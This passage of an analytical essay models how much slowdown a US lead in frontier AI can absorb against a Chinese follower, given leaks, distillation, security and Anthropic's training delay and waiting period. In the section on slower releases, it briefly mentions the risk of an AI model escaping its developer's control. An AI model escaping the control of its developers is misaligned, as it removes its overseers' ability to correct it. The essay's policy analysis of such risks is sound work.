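With open leaks, the leader loses more than half of its lead within a year in both cases. A follower whose own pace is 0.6 then overtakes it. A follower at 0.3 never does, because it can't stay ahead of a company it needs to copy, and it settles about 1.7 units behind. So mtslive may be right that a dependent follower wouldn't take the lead, but the United States would have little of its lead left.

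A follower may need three months to build a model from what it has already taken. If the leader closes the leaks on the day it slows to half speed, the follower can still gain 1.5 units on it in those three months. A leader that closes the leaks three months before it slows down avoids that loss.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

With a lead of *L* units and *s* below *r*, the slowdown can last *L*/(*r* − *s*) months before the follower draws level. Each of those months delays the leader's own progress by 1 − *s* months, so the total delay is:

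delay = (1 − s) · L / (r − s)

For a lead of six units, this gives:

| Follower's pace | Delay from a full stop, in months | Delay from working at half speed, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as fast as the leader's normal speed) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 12 | No limit |

The budget view is right in the top row, where six units of lead give the leader six months, however it spreads them out. Against a slower follower, a gentle slowdown gives the leader more time than a full stop, because the leader keeps making progress that the follower has to match. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower never loses its lead. If the follower's pace is 0.7, the leader could work 30% more slowly indefinitely.

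In September, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A fifteen-month lead would be long enough for such a delay, but a lead of six or seven months would not. Whether the United States could slow down that much alone without losing its lead therefore depends on closing the leaks and on how fast a follower would advance, which nobody has measured.

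Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. The group favors pausing research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the group would want the United States to resume research "as slowly as possible without losing to China". That means moving at about China's pace once the lead has shrunk to the smallest margin the group considers safe.

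The leader in these calculations has to be the US frontier as a whole, because if only one company slows down, Chinese developers can copy its competitors.

Parrack is more optimistic, because a US company that had used up its lead would still have more chips and could pull ahead again by returning to full speed. Parrack estimates that one leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a company could work at half speed with about a quarter of its research chips and use the rest for safety and security.

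Parrack also thinks that a slowdown may shrink the lead less than it appears to, because haste causes setbacks. By the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack discusses one weakness in the argument, which is that China might pool its chips in a single project while US companies stay divided.

### Slower releases and slower development

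Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. mtslive raises the different possibility that US companies agree to make new capabilities public more slowly but continue almost as fast internally.

Slower releases are better for the lead, because the leader keeps developing at its normal speed while followers have to wait for new models to distill. But slower releases don't give anyone more time to prepare for what the company is building in private. The employees who signed the July statement were worried about AI that automates AI research, and that work happens inside the companies. A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not it has been released.

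Slower development provides that time, but if the company sells each new model as soon as it's ready, distillers can start training on its outputs right away. A leader that wants both more time and a secure lead would have to slow its research and limit what it releases, which would lose it a lot of revenue.

US companies would release models less often whether they slowed down or only became more secretive, so a Chinese official who saw fewer releases couldn't tell which had happened.

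### When a month contains more progress

scaling01 writes that the length of the software tasks AI models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

If AI let the leader work at four times today's speed, the leader could cut that speed in half and still move twice as fast as it does now. A follower without comparable AI would continue to fall behind. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that "progress will still seem fast" under the slowdown it proposes.

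The leader's gap can grow if AI speeds up its research, which seems to be a reason to save the slowdown for later. Suppose a leader six months ahead develops AI that makes its research four times as fast, works at that speed for three months and then stops. It has made as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at its old speed, while a follower moving at that old speed has made three months' worth. The gap has grown from six months of progress at the old speed to 15.

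But the 15-unit lead allows a pause of only nine calendar months. Three months after the leader stops, the follower reaches the point at which AI speeds up research. With fewer chips, it might then go twice as fast as before instead of four times as fast, and it would catch up six months later. The pause would be shorter if the follower stole the leader's research model and reached the faster pace sooner.

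Nine months is still more than the six the leader could have had by stopping at the start. But the leader would also have spent three months developing AI at four times the normal speed, which the slowdown was supposed to prevent.

### Anthropic's training delay

The most concrete recent case of a slowdown is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

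If Anthropic's progress had stopped for those six weeks, it would have lost 1.4 months, between a sixth and a third of a four-to-eight-month lead. But Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. According to Lifland, the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is equivalent to working at 94% of normal speed for six weeks.

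The two assessments measure different things. If Anthropic's next product comes out six weeks late, a public index could show the company's lead shrinking by more than a month, even if its research had barely slowed.

Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The group estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

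Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate how long these waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They estimated a delay of 37 days from the 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. It may well be that weak as a safety measure, but such short delays also put less of the lead at risk. A six-month lead could cover a delay of 126 days, or about four months, even if the follower never slowed down. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject a 60-day wait, provided that all the leading US companies observe it,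 but a much stronger objection to slowing down alone for several years.

### Using the time to improve security

A company can slow down and improve its security at the same time, as Anthropic did with its delay. Parrack argues that a slowdown gives US companies time to protect themselves against espionage. Harjas goes further and thinks it makes no sense for the United States to let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. As an example of how far they have to go, Harjas cites the security startup Hacktron, which broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts.

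Suppose a leader works at half speed for six months with all leaks open, while the follower continues at the leader's normal speed. The lead falls from six units to three. If the leader closes the leaks during those months and then returns to full speed, a follower whose own pace is 0.6 units a month falls behind by 0.4 units a month, and the leader regains its six-unit lead after seven and a half months. After that, the leader is better off for having slowed down. If the follower's own pace is 0.9, the recovery takes two and a half years.

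Securing model weights matters more during a slowdown than before it, because a stolen copy of the leader's best model takes longer to go out of date. If a thief needs two months to copy a new model and get it running, and the leader is working at half speed, the thief is only one month of full-speed progress behind.

### Secrecy and trust between rivals

The strongest objection to combining a slowdown with secrecy is that nobody outside can confirm the slowdown. A rival government that can't see into US companies will probably assume they are still racing, and will have no reason to slow its own companies. Outside researchers also can't check whether a company spent the extra time on safety.

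Leaks might even reduce the pressure to race, because a company gains less from moving fast if rivals can copy the result at once. But a leader that had just lost its best model to a foreign state would have a strong reason to speed up, and little lead left to give up for the sake of caution.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, gives up the lead instead of protecting it. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Each side can destroy the other's computing power, which deters cheating. Lawfare's introduction to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says the aim is to use "tremendous transparency" between the United States and China to prevent a race. Under such an agreement, the United States would no longer need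 a lead to slow down safely.

Anthropic expects AI safety talks with China to be most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its advantage in computing power. People disagree about why China would agree to a slowdown. It might agree because it expected to lose the race, and a longer American lead would then help. Or it might agree because it could see that the United States had stopped racing, which secrecy would make harder to see. No comparable AI agreement exists to test either view.

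Outside evaluators may help avoid part of the conflict between keeping research secret and proving that it has slowed. Amodei wants them to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could confirm that a company had slowed its research without publishing its methods, though each evaluator would be another person who could leak those methods. The Chinese government would also have to trust evaluators chosen by a US company or the US government.
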